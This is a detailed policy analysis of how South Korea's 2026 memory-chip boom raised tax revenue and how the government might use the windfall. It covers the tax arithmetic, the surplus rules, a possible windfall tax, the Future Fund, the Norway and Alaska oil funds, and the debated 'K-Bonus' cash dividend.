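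The labour ministry, which had raised the idea of sharing excess gains, chose none of these measures. In July a spokeswoman told Jung that the ministry had not decided on the criteria or how to share the gains. "We do not intend to decide in advance what counts as excess gains," she said. The ministry wanted a public discussion first, which Kim Young-hoon said should start with a green paper, a document that sets out options for debate.

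## How chip profits become tax revenue

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix owe corporate tax on all their profit, so the government's revenue rose with the boom without any new law. South Korea has not agreed on what counts as excess profit, but collecting this tax doesn't require a definition. How much of the revenue could pay for a people's dividend depends on the tax rates, the budget forecast and the rules for dividing a surplus.

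### The tax on 100 won of extra profit

The top rate of corporate tax is 25 percent for income earned in 2026, up from 24 percent for 2025. It applies to taxable income above 300 billion won, which covers almost everything the two chipmakers earn. Local governments charge companies a further 2.5 percent as local income tax.

Suppose a chipmaker earns an extra 100 won and, like SK hynix, pays 10 won of it to employees as bonuses. The company deducts the bonuses as an expense and owes tax on the remaining 90 won. The employees owe income tax on the bonuses, at roughly 40 percent if they are as large as those expected in 2027. Suppose the company also pays out 8 percent of the 90 won as dividends, the share the Bank of Korea calculated for the two chipmakers in the first half of 2026. The basic tax on dividends is 14 percent, although people with large investment incomes can owe much more. Local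 income tax adds a tenth to each of these taxes.

| Tax | Calculation | Central government (won) | Local governments (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 25% of 90 | 22.5 | 2.3 |
| Income tax on bonuses | 40% of 10 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Income tax on dividends | 14% of 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 27.5 | 2.8 |

Tax credits, which companies subtract from their tax bills, reduce the total. Since 2025, large companies have been able to claim credits worth 20 percent of their spending on chipmaking equipment and a larger share of their spending on chip research. In the first half of 2026, the chipmakers put about 12 percent of their additional surplus into buildings and equipment. If all of that qualified, the equipment credit would be worth about 2 won in this example, and the total tax would fall from about 30 won to 28. Large companies can't use credits to reduce their corporate tax below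 17 percent of taxable income.

Investment tax credits may help explain why SK hynix's tax came to 22 percent of its pre-tax profit in the first quarter, below the combined rate of 27.5 percent. But the credits depend on how much a company invests, so if the price of memory doubles and the company invests no more than it had planned, it owes the full rate on the extra profit.

### Comparison with the Bank of Korea's estimate

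The Bank of Korea expects the government to receive 177 trillion won of the boom's 576 trillion won in additional value added, or 31 percent. That is slightly more than in the example, mainly because companies also pay tax on investment gains. The Bank found that the two chipmakers' corporate tax equalled 29 percent of their additional operating surplus in the first half, which is above the statutory rate. SK hynix's large investment gains in that period increased its tax but not its operating surplus.

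The Bank's other figures add up to roughly the same total. Twenty-nine percent of the 520 trillion won operating surplus is 151 trillion won. Households receive 55 trillion in pay and about 11 trillion in dividends but keep 41 trillion, so about 25 trillion goes to income tax and social insurance. Adding this to the 151 trillion gives about 176 trillion won.

Only part of the 177 trillion won is available for a dividend. Some of it belongs to local governments or the social insurance funds, and the central government will not collect much of the rest until 2027. The finance ministry expects national tax revenue to rise by only 104.7 trillion won in 2026, and that figure includes growth unrelated to chips.

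### Why much of the tax arrives in 2027

A company whose financial year ends in December pays corporate tax in two main stages. By the end of August, it makes an interim payment for the first half of the year. It pays the balance by the end of the following March. It can delay up to half of either payment by a month, or longer if it is a small business.

Many companies can make an interim tax payment in August equal to half of the previous year's tax, but those in South Korea's large business groups have to calculate it from their actual first-half results. Without that rule, Samsung and SK hynix could have based their August payments on the much lower profits of 2025.

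Corporate tax revenue rose suddenly in August and September 2026. From January to July, it totalled 51.8 trillion won, only 4.4 trillion more than a year earlier (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). By the end of September, it had reached 127.8 trillion (金融界, 2026, *韩国9月税收同比增26.4万亿韩元，企划财政部称芯片厂商盈利改善推高企业税*). August and September therefore brought in 76 trillion won, about 47.5 trillion more than in the same months of 2025. 김 (2026), in *반도체가 벌고, 세금이 거뒀다···9월 법인세 전년比 23조원 폭증*, linked September's jump to the second instalments of the interim payments.

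The government's deficit, excluding social security funds, also shrank quickly, from 84.4 trillion won for the first half of the year (KDI's *Republic of Korea Economic Bulletin* (2026)) to 32 trillion for the first nine months (Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026)).

The tax authorities don't publish individual companies' bills, so the chipmakers' share has to be estimated. Their operating profit in the first half was nearly 245 trillion won. If they paid 20 percent of it in national corporate tax after credits, about the rate SK hynix's first-quarter accounts suggest, their interim payments came to 49 trillion won. *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (Jun, 2026) gave a similar figure in August, reporting that the two companies' earnings would add more than $35 billion to government revenue, or about 50 trillion won at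 the time. At 49 trillion won, the interim payments alone would provide a little over a third of all corporate tax for 2026 and about a tenth of all national tax.

Most of the tax on their 2026 profits is still to come. The ministry expects the two companies to earn 638 trillion won this year, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The first half accounts for 38 percent of that, so they will pay tax on the other 62 percent in spring 2027. In August 2027 they will make an interim payment for the first half of 2027.

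*Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026) reports that the ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax in 2027. In June the government expected the two chipmakers to pay about 125 trillion won in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025, according to Jung. They therefore paid at most about 25 trillion in 2025, and all other companies paid around 60 trillion. If the other companies pay the same in 2027, the two chipmakers would have to pay about 157 trillion won to meet the forecast.

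At a 20 percent rate, Samsung and SK hynix would owe about 79 trillion won for the second half of 2026. If their profits then held steady, they would owe the same amount for the first half of 2027. The total would be about 157 trillion won, so the forecast is reasonable even without further profit growth. The spring payment is fairly certain because the companies have already earned most of the profit. The August payment is less certain, and if profits in early 2027 were a fifth lower, the government would collect about 16 trillion won less than it expects.

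### How much excess tax revenue there is

The excess is large partly because the original forecast for 2026 was very low. On 29 August 2025, the ministry predicted national tax revenue of 390.2 trillion won, with corporate tax growing by only about 3 trillion (Asia Economy's *Next Year's Tax Revenue to Reach 390 Trillion Won* (2025)). Corporate tax is now on course to grow by almost 52 trillion. The ministry would have had to foresee the surge in memory prices several months before it began to raise profits.

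In March, the government planned a supplementary budget to cushion the economic effects of the war in the Middle East and said it would fund the measures entirely from excess tax revenue, according to Asia Economy's *National Tax Revenue Up 3.8 Trillion Won Year-on-Year* (2026). The National Assembly passed the budget in April and raised the revenue forecast by 25.2 trillion won, to 415.4 trillion.

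Forecasts of the remaining excess then kept rising. In mid-June, analysts expected a little over 15 trillion won (Kim 2026, Herald Business). A few days later, Ha Geonhyeong of Shinhan Investment predicted more than 30 trillion (Asia Economy's *10% Nominal Growth Rate... Allocation of Excess Semiconductor Tax Revenue*). On 30 September, the ministry put total revenue for the year at 478.6 trillion won, which made the excess 63.2 trillion.

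| 2026 revenue (trillion won) | April budget | September estimate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 101.3 | 136.4 | 35.1 |
| Income tax | 136.8 | 152.4 | 15.6 |
| All other taxes | 177.3 | 189.8 | 12.5 |
| Total | 415.4 | 478.6 | 63.2 |

Corporate tax makes up 56 percent of the 63.2 trillion won in excess tax revenue. Chips also contributed to the rest, through bonuses and a special dividend that Samsung plans to pay. But taxes on share trading rose sharply, and property sales brought in more capital gains tax, so calling the whole excess "chip money" overstates the chipmakers' direct contribution.

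The 63.2 trillion won also leaves out the excess that the government spent in April. The excess over the original budget is 88.4 trillion won, so any comparison between a proposed dividend and "the surplus" depends on which budget is used.

The newest figures support the September estimate. The government collected 47.1 trillion won in tax in October, 14.6 percent more than a year earlier, bringing the ten-month total to about 432 trillion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's Oct tax revenue grows in double digits on strong income* (2026). To reach the estimate of 478.6 trillion, it needs another 46.5 trillion in November and December, compared with about 43 trillion in the same months of 2025. If revenue keeps growing at October's rate, the year's total will exceed the estimate by about 3 trillion won.

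### Earlier forecasting errors

Errors in tax revenue forecasts averaged 4.8 percent from 2011 to 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Announcement of 2025 National Tax Revenue Re-estimate* (2025). Since then they have mostly been much larger, in both directions.

| Year | Original budget (trillion won) | Collected | Difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 282.7 | 344.1 | +61.4 | +22% |
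| 2022 | 343.4 | 395.9 | +52.5 | +15% |
| 2023 | 400.5 | 344.1 | −56.4 | −14% |
| 2024 | 367.3 | 336.5 | −30.8 | −8% |
| 2025 | 382.4 | 373.9 | −8.5 | −2% |
| 2026 | 390.2 | 478.6 (estimate) | +88.4 | +23% |

The shortfalls from 2023 to 2025 total 95.7 trillion won, so even the record excess of 2026 would not quite cover them.

Chips were a major cause of the errors. The ministry prepared its 2023 forecast in the summer of 2022, before it was clear how deep the memory slump would be. Samsung and SK hynix then lost so much money that they owed no South Korean corporate tax for 2023. Corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. The government borrowed from its other funds and held back some of the money it had budgeted for local governments and schools.

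Revenue forecasts can be wrong even late in the year. In September 2025 the ministry expected tax revenue to fall 2.2 trillion won short of that year's supplementary budget, but revenue ended the year 1.8 trillion won above it.

The government is becoming more dependent on company profits. Corporate tax will provide 37.1 percent of national tax revenue in 2027, according to 임 (2026), which implies total revenue of about 584 trillion won. The first forecast for 2027 was 412 trillion won. As recently as July, the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, described revenue of more than 500 trillion won as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity (Financial News (2026)). If the newest forecast proves accurate, 2027 will be another record year for revenue, but there will be no revenue above the forecast to pay for a dividend.

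### What the law does with a surplus

By law, the central government passes 19.24 percent of most national taxes to local governments and 20.79 percent to regional education offices. These shares also apply to revenue above forecast, so the central government keeps about 60 won of every extra 100 won in corporate tax.

What happens to the 60 won depends on when the government decides to use it. If the National Assembly passes a supplementary budget during the year, the government can spend all 60. This happened in 2022, when a supplementary budget drew on 53.3 trillion won of expected excess revenue and about 23 trillion won went to local governments and education offices. But the law allows a supplementary budget only in circumstances such as war, a major disaster, a recession or mass unemployment. The Middle East war provided a reason in April, but it would be harder to justify a supplementary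 budget on the basis of a record boom.

Any of the money the government doesn't spend that year becomes part of its annual surplus, and the National Finance Act sets the order in which the surplus is used. After the local shares are taken out, at least 30 percent of what remains goes to a fund that repays the cost of rescuing banks after the Asian financial crisis. At least 30 percent of the rest goes to repaying other government debt. The government can put the remainder into a supplementary budget or carry it over into the next year's revenue.

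| Use of 100 won of year-end surplus | Won | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Local governments, 19.24% | 19.2 | 80.8 |
| Education offices, 20.79% | 20.8 | 60.0 |
| Bank rescue fund, at least 30% of 60.0 | 18.0 | 42.0 |
| Other government debt, at least 30% of 42.0 | 12.6 | 29.4 |

So at most about 29 won of each 100 won of national tax could pay for a dividend. An extra 100 won of chip profit produces 27.5 won of national tax before credits, of which 16.5 won remains after the local shares and about 8 won after the minimum debt payments.

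The same percentages applied to the whole 63.2 trillion won leave about 38 trillion for a supplementary budget during the year, or 18.6 trillion after the accounts close. These figures are rough because the local shares don't apply to every tax. For example, revenue from the special tax for rural development has risen sharply with stock trading, but it goes into a separate account for farming and fishing communities.

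The government had also begun to use the money by the autumn. It planned to issue several trillion won less in bonds from October, according to Edaily's *반도체 호황에 초과세수 63조* (2026). The law allows it to pay off bonds from the same year with expected excess revenue before it divides up any surplus, and doing so leaves less for a dividend.

The year-end surplus includes other income and money that ministries didn't spend, as well as any excess tax revenue. In 2025 tax revenue missed the original budget by 8.5 trillion won, but the government still had 6.9 trillion left when it closed its accounts on 10 February 2026. It carried over 3.7 trillion to pay for delayed spending, leaving a net surplus of 3.2 trillion (Financial News (2026)). On the same timetable, the surplus for 2026 will be known in February 2027. The government can't use it until the president has approved the accounts, usually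 in April.

A surplus in this sense can exist alongside a deficit. In the first nine months of 2026, the government spent 32 trillion won more than it received, excluding social security funds, and its debt was 1,369.4 trillion won. The government would therefore have to borrow more than it otherwise would to pay a dividend. South Korea had the same argument in 2021. Revenue was nearly 60 trillion won higher than a year earlier, and the ruling party wanted to use the excess for relief payments to all citizens despite a deficit of about 75 trillion won, Son reported in *Even with increased tax revenue... Fiscal deficit reaches 75 trillion won*. Lee Jae Myung, then the party's presidential candidate, had called for the payments but dropped the idea within days.

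### A windfall tax

A windfall tax would raise far more than the present rules. One model is the European Union's 2022 levy on oil, gas and coal companies. On top of ordinary tax, they paid at least 33 percent of any profits beyond 120 percent of their average for the previous four years.

SK hynix's operating profit averaged about 17.5 trillion won a year from 2022 to 2025, so its threshold under the European formula would be 21 trillion. The company earned 181.4 trillion in the first nine months of 2026. The levy on the difference would be about 53 trillion won, more than the 45 trillion the company would owe in ordinary corporate tax before credits. Including local income tax, SK hynix would pay about 60 won in tax on each additional 100 won of profit.

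Supporters can argue that expecting such a levy would have deterred little past investment. Samsung and SK hynix built their current factories without expecting prices as high as those of 2026, so they would have built them even if they had known the government would take part of the windfall.

The objection that Choi Eun-seok raised in May applies here, because companies would expect the government to impose a windfall tax again. Suppose a planned factory has an equal chance of earning 100 won or losing 50. Its average profit is 25 won, or 18.75 after a 25 percent tax if the company can deduct its losses in full. A windfall tax of one-third on any profit above 40 won would take another 20 won if the factory succeeds and give nothing back if it fails, so the average would fall to 8.75 won. That cuts the expected profit by more than half, although the tax applies only in good times. The objection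 is serious in the memory business, where companies rely on profits from booms to survive slumps.

South Korea's constitution bars retroactive laws that take away property rights, so a tax on profits from years that have already ended would face a legal challenge. A tax on only future profits would be legally safer, but if memory prices fall in 2028, it might apply to just one year of high profits.

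The Democratic Party proposed a similar measure in November 2023, when Lee led it in opposition. The bill would have taken up to 40 percent of banks' net interest income above 120 percent of its recent average, but it did not become law.

Raising the ordinary tax rate would avoid having to define a windfall. Each additional percentage point would raise about 6 trillion won from the two chipmakers' expected 2026 profits. But the higher rate would also apply to other large companies, including those that gained nothing from the boom, unless the law singled out chipmakers.

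### Suspending tax credits for chip investment

At the government forum on 23 July, the economist Jeong Seung-il proposed suspending the chipmakers' tax credits while the boom lasts. He would spend the extra revenue on research by suppliers of materials, parts and equipment, and on training, basic science and industrial infrastructure, iNews24 reported. His plan would support the chip industry rather than pay for a people's dividend.

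Jeong argues that the credits exist to encourage investment, and that companies with this much cash can invest without them. The Bank of Korea expects companies to put 62 trillion won of the boom's gains into buildings and equipment in 2026. If all of that qualified for the 20 percent credit, suspending the credit would raise about 12 trillion won. The actual amount could be lower because many buildings don't qualify, or higher because the companies also claim credits for investment they would have made in an ordinary year.

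However, a credit also affects companies with plenty of cash. A machine priced at 100 won costs the company 80 won after the credit, so removing the credit makes it 25 percent more expensive. Some machines worth buying at 80 won are not worth buying at 100. A company might also wait for the credit to return, or build abroad. The United States, for example, offers a 35 percent credit for chip factories whose construction begins by the end of 2026.

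Suspending the credit during a boom could also dampen the memory cycle, because new plants would cost more in good years and less in bad ones, pushing some investment into slumps. But companies can't plan around a credit if they don't know when the government will declare the boom over.

The government's growth strategy for the second half of 2026 includes a new tax credit for goods produced in South Korea, according to the August issue of *Nara Economy*.

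## What to do with the extra revenue: public investment, a savings fund or cash

The government could invest the extra revenue from the chip boom in projects meant to make the country richer, save it and spend only the returns, or pay it to citizens immediately. South Korea mostly chose investment in December 2026, when the National Assembly created the Future Fund. But the fund will also hold a large reserve, so the argument over saving and cash payments has continued.

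### How the Future Fund gets its money

In June President Lee wanted to return part of the excess profits to the public, but the plan his government announced a few weeks later was mainly about investment. On 5 July his chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, told a meeting with the ruling party that a new fund would pay for major AI and chip projects. According to Pandey, in *South Korea Eyes Public Fund From AI-Driven Semiconductor Profits Amid Economic Surge*, the fund would also reduce inequality and help young people find homes and jobs and start businesses. Kang said the government should not spend the money "carelessly".

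The government included the fund in the growth strategy it presented on 14 July. In *Nara Economy*'s *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), the finance ministry contrasted it with an ordinary budget, which the government spends within the year. The fund is supposed to provide steady money for young people, education, the regions and advanced industries over a longer period.

Officials calculate the average growth of internal taxes (most national taxes, but not customs duties) over the past ten years and put whatever the government collects above that trend into the fund, regardless of the budget forecast. They call this money "additional" revenue instead of excess revenue. The People Power Party dismissed the new term as wordplay that undermined fiscal rules, Newspim reported on 6 July.

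Excess revenue is measured against the government's forecast, while additional revenue is measured against a trend. An accurate forecast for 2027 would leave no excess revenue, but the government still expected 158.5 trillion won of additional revenue when it drew up its plan. Measuring against a trend therefore removes one weakness of Kim Yong-beom's people's dividend. The opposition still had a point, because the government must use part of any year-end surplus to repay debt, and the new method avoids this rule by putting additional revenue into the fund first.

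Local governments lose from this change because they normally receive 19.24 percent of internal taxes. If the trend is 100 won and the government collects 150, they would get 28.9 won under the old method. If 50 won goes into the fund first, they would get 19.24 percent of the remaining 100, or 19.2 won.

On 158.5 trillion won, the regions would lose about 30 trillion. The opposition lawmaker Bae Jun-young objected to this in August, saying the central government had offered to help the regions but had given no guarantee (김 and 송, 2026, *박홍근 "100조 이상 미래대응기금, 세수 변동성 완화장치로*). The fund's 2027 plan includes 9.8 trillion won of spending on the regions, about a third of that estimated loss.

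### What the Future Fund will pay for

The National Assembly passed the Future Fund Act on 2 December by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to Edaily's *미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The fund will start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $153 billion). The government had planned 162.3 trillion won but then decided to add up to 40.4 trillion won of excess revenue from 2026, as 임 (2026) reported in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*.

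| Account | Planned spending in 2027 (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Growth industries | 13.71 |
| Regions | 9.85 |
| Education and talent | 9.03 |
| Young people | 6.38 |
| Total | 38.97 |

The fund will hold another 129.2 trillion won in reserve for future investment and for years when tax revenue falls. The rest of the 201.5 trillion won appears to include transfers to other parts of the budget. For example, the government plans to give 5 trillion won to a public housing fund.

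Kang told the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo that some of the money would go towards electricity and water supplies for chip plants. Samsung and SK hynix had just announced an 800 trillion won project, funded with public and private money, to build a chipmaking centre in the southwest, so some of the tax they pay will come back to them as infrastructure. That may be a sensible investment for the country, but it does little to spread the gains the way Kim Yong-beom had wanted.

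Park Hong-keun, the budget minister, argues that investment will raise the economy's long-term growth rate and so bring in more tax later. Taxes and social insurance contributions take a little over a quarter of South Korea's GDP, so a project that costs 100 won has to add nearly 400 won to GDP over its life before the government gets its money back. A power line or a research programme that adds less can still be worth funding, because the public also keeps the income that the government doesn't tax, but the government can't count on extra revenue to cover its cost.

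Some of the spending has little to do with growth. Ruling-party lawmaker Jeong Tae-ho said on 3 December that the fund would provide 2 trillion won of a 3.2 trillion won increase in the firefighting budget, Herald Business reported. Fire services may well need the money, but an ordinary budget covers this kind of cost.

A government fund usually has a narrow purpose, which limits what officials can do with it. But the Future Fund covers growth, young people, education and the regions, so almost any programme could qualify. Even within the Rebuilding Korea Party, which usually sides with the government, critics called the fund an overdraft account for avoiding the Assembly's scrutiny, according to 김 and 송.

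### Who controls the Future Fund

The government wanted the power to change each of the fund's main spending items by up to 30 percent without a vote. This became the hardest issue in the 2027 budget negotiations, and the parties settled it only on 2 December, the legal deadline. They lowered the limit to 20 percent and allowed the government to repay bonds with the fund's spare money, iNews24 reported.

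The 20 percent limit was a smaller concession than it looked, because it is the standard limit for most government funds. 임 pointed out that many items are worth trillions of won, so officials can still move large sums on their own. If the whole growth account were a single item, they could change it by 2.7 trillion won.

The Assembly also moved 11 programmes worth 6.9 trillion won out of the fund, including an allowance for children and grants for people who marry or have a baby. In September the opposition lawmaker Song Eon-seok had demanded that cash handouts be removed from the fund, NewsTomato reported. But the government will now pay for these programmes from its general budget and other funds, so the change mainly affects the accounts rather than the families who receive the money.

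### Saving while in debt

The fund will hold its reserve while the government is still borrowing. In *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충* (박, 2026), some experts complained that the government was still borrowing money to save it, while others called the revised fund a reasonable compromise.

The government plans to issue 17.5 trillion won less in net new bonds in 2027 than it would have otherwise, but its debt will keep growing, as 김 (2026) reported in *국채 발행 17.5조 줄인다지만…세수 호황에도 늘어나는 나랏빚*. The reserve equals about 9 percent of the government's debt at the end of September. The new law allows, but doesn't require, the government to use the reserve to repay debt.

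Whether saving makes sense depends on what the reserve earns. Suppose the government pays 3.5 percent interest on its debt. If it keeps the 129.2 trillion won in safe deposits that earn 3 percent, it loses about 0.6 trillion won a year compared with repaying debt, a modest cost for having money available when chip tax revenue falls. If it instead buys shares and other assets that earn 5 percent on average, it gains about 1.9 trillion won a year, but it could lose far more in a bad year, perhaps when it needs the money.

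The government may need the reserve soon. The National Assembly Budget Office expects extra revenue of 167.8 trillion won in 2027 and more in 2028, but none in 2029 or 2030, according to 임. That fits the forecasts of cheaper memory in 2028, because companies pay much of their tax in the year after they earn the profit. If the fund kept spending 39 trillion won a year, the reserve alone would last a little over three years.

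The reserve will run out sooner if the Assembly keeps finding other uses for it. The parties raised the 2027 budget by 4.1 trillion won and agreed to take the money from the reserve. Some of the increase will go towards childcare fees and allowances for war veterans, which temporary revenue is a poor way to fund because the government will have to pay them every year.

### How Norway and Alaska share oil money

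A permanent savings fund avoids this problem by paying out only what its capital earns. Norway and Alaska both built such funds from oil revenue, but only Alaska pays its residents a dividend.

Norway's government puts its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may spend the fund's expected real return, meaning its return after inflation. It first estimated this return at 4 percent a year, then lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. At 3 percent, an oil boom that adds 500 kroner to the fund gives the budget only 15 kroner more in a normal year. The government can take more than 3 percent in a recession and should take less when the economy is booming. Parliament decides how to spend the money as part of the ordinary budget.

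A 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Lawmakers can't spend this principal, but since 1982 the state has used some of the earnings to pay a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a special payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025.

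Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the state's fund but not the dividend. For decades the state paid out roughly half of the fund's earnings, averaged over five years. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half because oil prices had fallen and the state was short of money. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the dividend needed lawmakers' approval like any other spending. Lawmakers have since allowed the state to withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and they argue over how to split the money between dividends and public services. A South Korean dividend fund would face the same pressure to cut payments the first time tax revenue fell.

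### Oil that the state owns and profits that it taxes

The oil under Alaska's state land and Norway's seabed belonged to the public before companies extracted it. Companies pay Alaska royalties because the state owns the oil, so sharing that money among residents is close to paying owners an ordinary dividend.

Norway gets much of its oil money through taxes, as South Korea does with its extra chip revenue, but Norway's oil tax includes a charge for extracting something that belongs to the state. Oil companies there pay 78 percent tax on their profits, compared with 22 percent for most other companies, and they know the rate before they drill. Samsung and SK hynix don't extract anything from public property, and they pay the same tax rate as other large South Korean companies. South Koreans have a say over that tax revenue, as they do over all taxes, but no claim as owners to receive it in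 cash.

Oil also runs out, so a country that sells its oil and spends the money ends up with less wealth. Norway saves to keep some of that wealth for later generations. Taxing chip profits doesn't use up a natural resource, so the case for saving chip revenue depends on the boom being temporary. That is a good reason to save for the next slump but a weaker one for keeping the money forever.

Norway's fund is also worth far more than its government owes, whereas South Korea's government would be building a fund while owing more than 1,300 trillion won.

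### A South Korean fund that pays dividends

South Korean officials had discussed parts of this idea before they settled on the Future Fund. In June the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, proposed putting surplus chip tax revenue into a sovereign wealth fund to save for future generations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?*. The newspaper compared the proposal to Singapore, where the government can spend up to half of the returns on its national savings. Those returns provide as much as a fifth of Singapore's budget and help pay for public services. Koo's plan was also a way to save, not a payment to each citizen.

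Kim Min-seok, who later proposed the K-Bonus, was still prime minister on 24 June, when he told a World Economic Forum meeting in China that South Korea could combine the wealth from AI with "ideas such as basic income", according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026). He wanted South Korea to run experiments and share the results with other countries, but admitted the government had no clear answer yet.

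A fund like Alaska's would combine Koo's savings plan with the direct payments that Oh Jun-ho of the Basic Income Policy Institute called for in July. If the government turned the Future Fund's whole reserve of 129.2 trillion won into permanent capital and paid out 3 percent a year, as Norway does, it could distribute 3.9 trillion won a year, or roughly 75,000 won ($57) to each of about 51.7 million people. The table shows how much capital a larger dividend would need.

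| Capital (trillion won) | Yearly payout at 3% (trillion won) | Per person (won) |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 3.9 | 75,000 |
| 500 | 15.0 | 290,000 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 580,000 |
| about 1,700 | 51.7 | 1,000,000 |

A dividend of one million won per person a year would need more capital than the government's entire debt, and more than half of South Korea's 2026 GDP. The reserve would take about 88 years to reach that size if it grew by 3 percent a year after inflation and the government paid nothing out. Adding 50 trillion won every year would shorten that to about 21 years, but the budget office expects only two years of additional revenue.

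So a fund could give South Koreans a small dividend that lasts or a large one many decades from now, but it couldn't do much for households in 2027. Children would gain the most, because they would collect the dividend the longest.

The choice of investments would matter too. Norway invests abroad partly so that its savings don't fall in value along with its own economy. South Korea's growth strategy instead calls for a sovereign wealth fund that supports strategic industries and overseas supply chains. If that fund bought shares in chip companies, a slump in memory prices would reduce both the tax revenue going into the fund and the value of its holdings.

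### The K-Bonus

Kim Min-seok proposed paying out cash now. According to ETNews, a South Korean technology daily, he wrote on X on 30 November that it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a people's dividend or "K-Bonus" when real incomes were falling and domestic demand was weak. He cited a Bank of Korea estimate, published the day before, that households would receive only 41 trillion won of the 576 trillion won in additional value added from the chip boom.

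Kim Yong-beom wanted a permanent principle for sharing the gains, while Kim Min-seok tied the payment to hard times for households. Excess tax revenue usually disappears in a slump, but in late 2026 the chipmakers were booming while many households were not. With a reserve like the Future Fund's, the government could also make such payments in an ordinary slump, if it had not already spent the money.

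The proposal is also in tension with Kim Min-seok's speech to the Assembly on 7 September. NewsTomato reported that he promised to be the first to object if the government used the Future Fund like pocket money. But he also said in the speech that the parties could adjust the fund's goals if they discussed it and the public agreed.

Critics attacked the K-Bonus at once. Within a day, on 1 December, Kim Min-seok said he had not made a firm decision and that the idea needed full discussion, according to the news agency Yonhap. Two days later Kwon Chil-seung, the party's policy chief, called the K-Bonus an "idea". He told reporters that tax revenue from two big companies was not reaching ordinary households and that the party had to look at ways to change this. The 2027 budget, which the Assembly passed that week, has no money for a K-Bonus.

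### Whether the Future Fund could pay for it

Kwon suggested at the same press conference that the money could come from the Future Fund, because the government had discretion over about 20 percent of it. He added that the party should consider a supplementary budget if necessary.

Kim Bo-kyoung (2026) reported in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* that some analysts calculated how much 20 percent of the fund's planned spending of 38.97 trillion won would be per person. The total is about 7.8 trillion won. Divided among 51.7 million people, that is about 150,000 won ($114) each, or 600,000 won for a family of four.

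Rhie Sang-min, a senior research fellow at the Fiscal Reform Institute, told Kim Bo-kyoung that the government can't use the 20 percent rule in this way. The rule lets the government increase or reduce programmes already in the spending plan. The 2027 plan has no people's dividend, so there is no amount to increase. Even if the rule allowed a new programme, the government could raise 7.8 trillion won only by cutting everything else in the fund by a fifth.

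Heo Young, a ruling-party colleague of Kwon's, also made the idea harder to defend by telling the same press conference that the party would strictly keep spending within the fund's four accounts. A payment to everyone doesn't obviously fit any of them.

The reserve is a more realistic source. *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* (이, 2026) reported that it was too late to add a cash payment to the 2027 budget, but that the government could in theory draw on the reserve for a supplementary budget early in the year. Rhie agreed that the government could transfer the reserve to its general account, but stressed that the Assembly would have to approve spending it on a new programme.

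The ruling party could probably win that vote, since the Future Fund Act received 158 votes in the 300-seat Assembly. The legal conditions for a supplementary budget may be harder to meet during a boom. Supporters would have to argue that weak household incomes count as a serious enough change in economic conditions.

With a supplementary budget, the K-Bonus would also not have to be 150,000 won, a figure that comes only from the 20 percent rule. Paying each person one million won would cost 51.7 trillion won, or 40 percent of the reserve. Paying out the whole reserve would give everyone a one-time payment of about 2.5 million won.

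### Falling incomes and weak shops

Supporters of the K-Bonus can point to several weak economic figures. Households' real income fell 2.1 percent in the third quarter. Retail sales fell 4.2 percent from September to October, the steepest monthly drop since July 2020, according to Kim Bo-kyoung. Employment was 139,000 higher in October than a year earlier, compared with an average gain of 193,000 in 2025.

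A bonus of 150,000 won per person would roughly offset the fall in real income, but only for three months. An average household has a little over two people and would receive about 330,000 won, or 2 percent of its quarterly income. Unless the government paid again a year later, the household's income would then look lower by comparison. This had just happened with the consumption coupons of 2025, whose absence explains most of the fall that Kim Min-seok wanted to offset.

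One month of retail sales is an unreliable guide, and shopping for the Chuseok holiday in September may have made October's sales look weaker. Youth employment has fallen for 49 months in a row, so the decline began well before the chip boom, and a single payment is unlikely to reverse it.

The government could help the neediest people more by paying fewer people. With the same 7.8 trillion won, it could give 750,000 won to each person in the poorest fifth of the population, where households' income from work had fallen 9.2 percent. But the dividend would then no longer go to all citizens, and paying everyone is central to the idea's appeal.

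### Vote-buying

Insight reported that the People Power Party called the K-Bonus a cash handout meant to win votes at the next general election, and that its leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, described it as populism. The election is in April 2028, more than a year after a payment in early 2027 would arrive, so a single bonus would be a poor way to buy votes. A repeat payment closer to the election would make the suspicion more reasonable.

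Setting a rule in advance would answer this objection better than denying it. The government could promise, for instance, to pay out a fixed share of the reserve whenever real household income had fallen for two quarters in a row. Politicians then couldn't choose the date or raise the amount before an election. Kim Min-seok's condition about falling real incomes is a step toward such a rule, but he gave no threshold or amount.

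### Inflation and interest rates

Park Choong-kwon, a spokesperson for the People Power Party, said the ruling party wanted to put money into the economy while the central bank was trying to take it out. The Bank of Korea had raised its interest rate to 3.25 percent in late November, its third increase in the second half of the year. Higher rates reduce inflation by discouraging borrowing and spending, but a cash payment would encourage spending.

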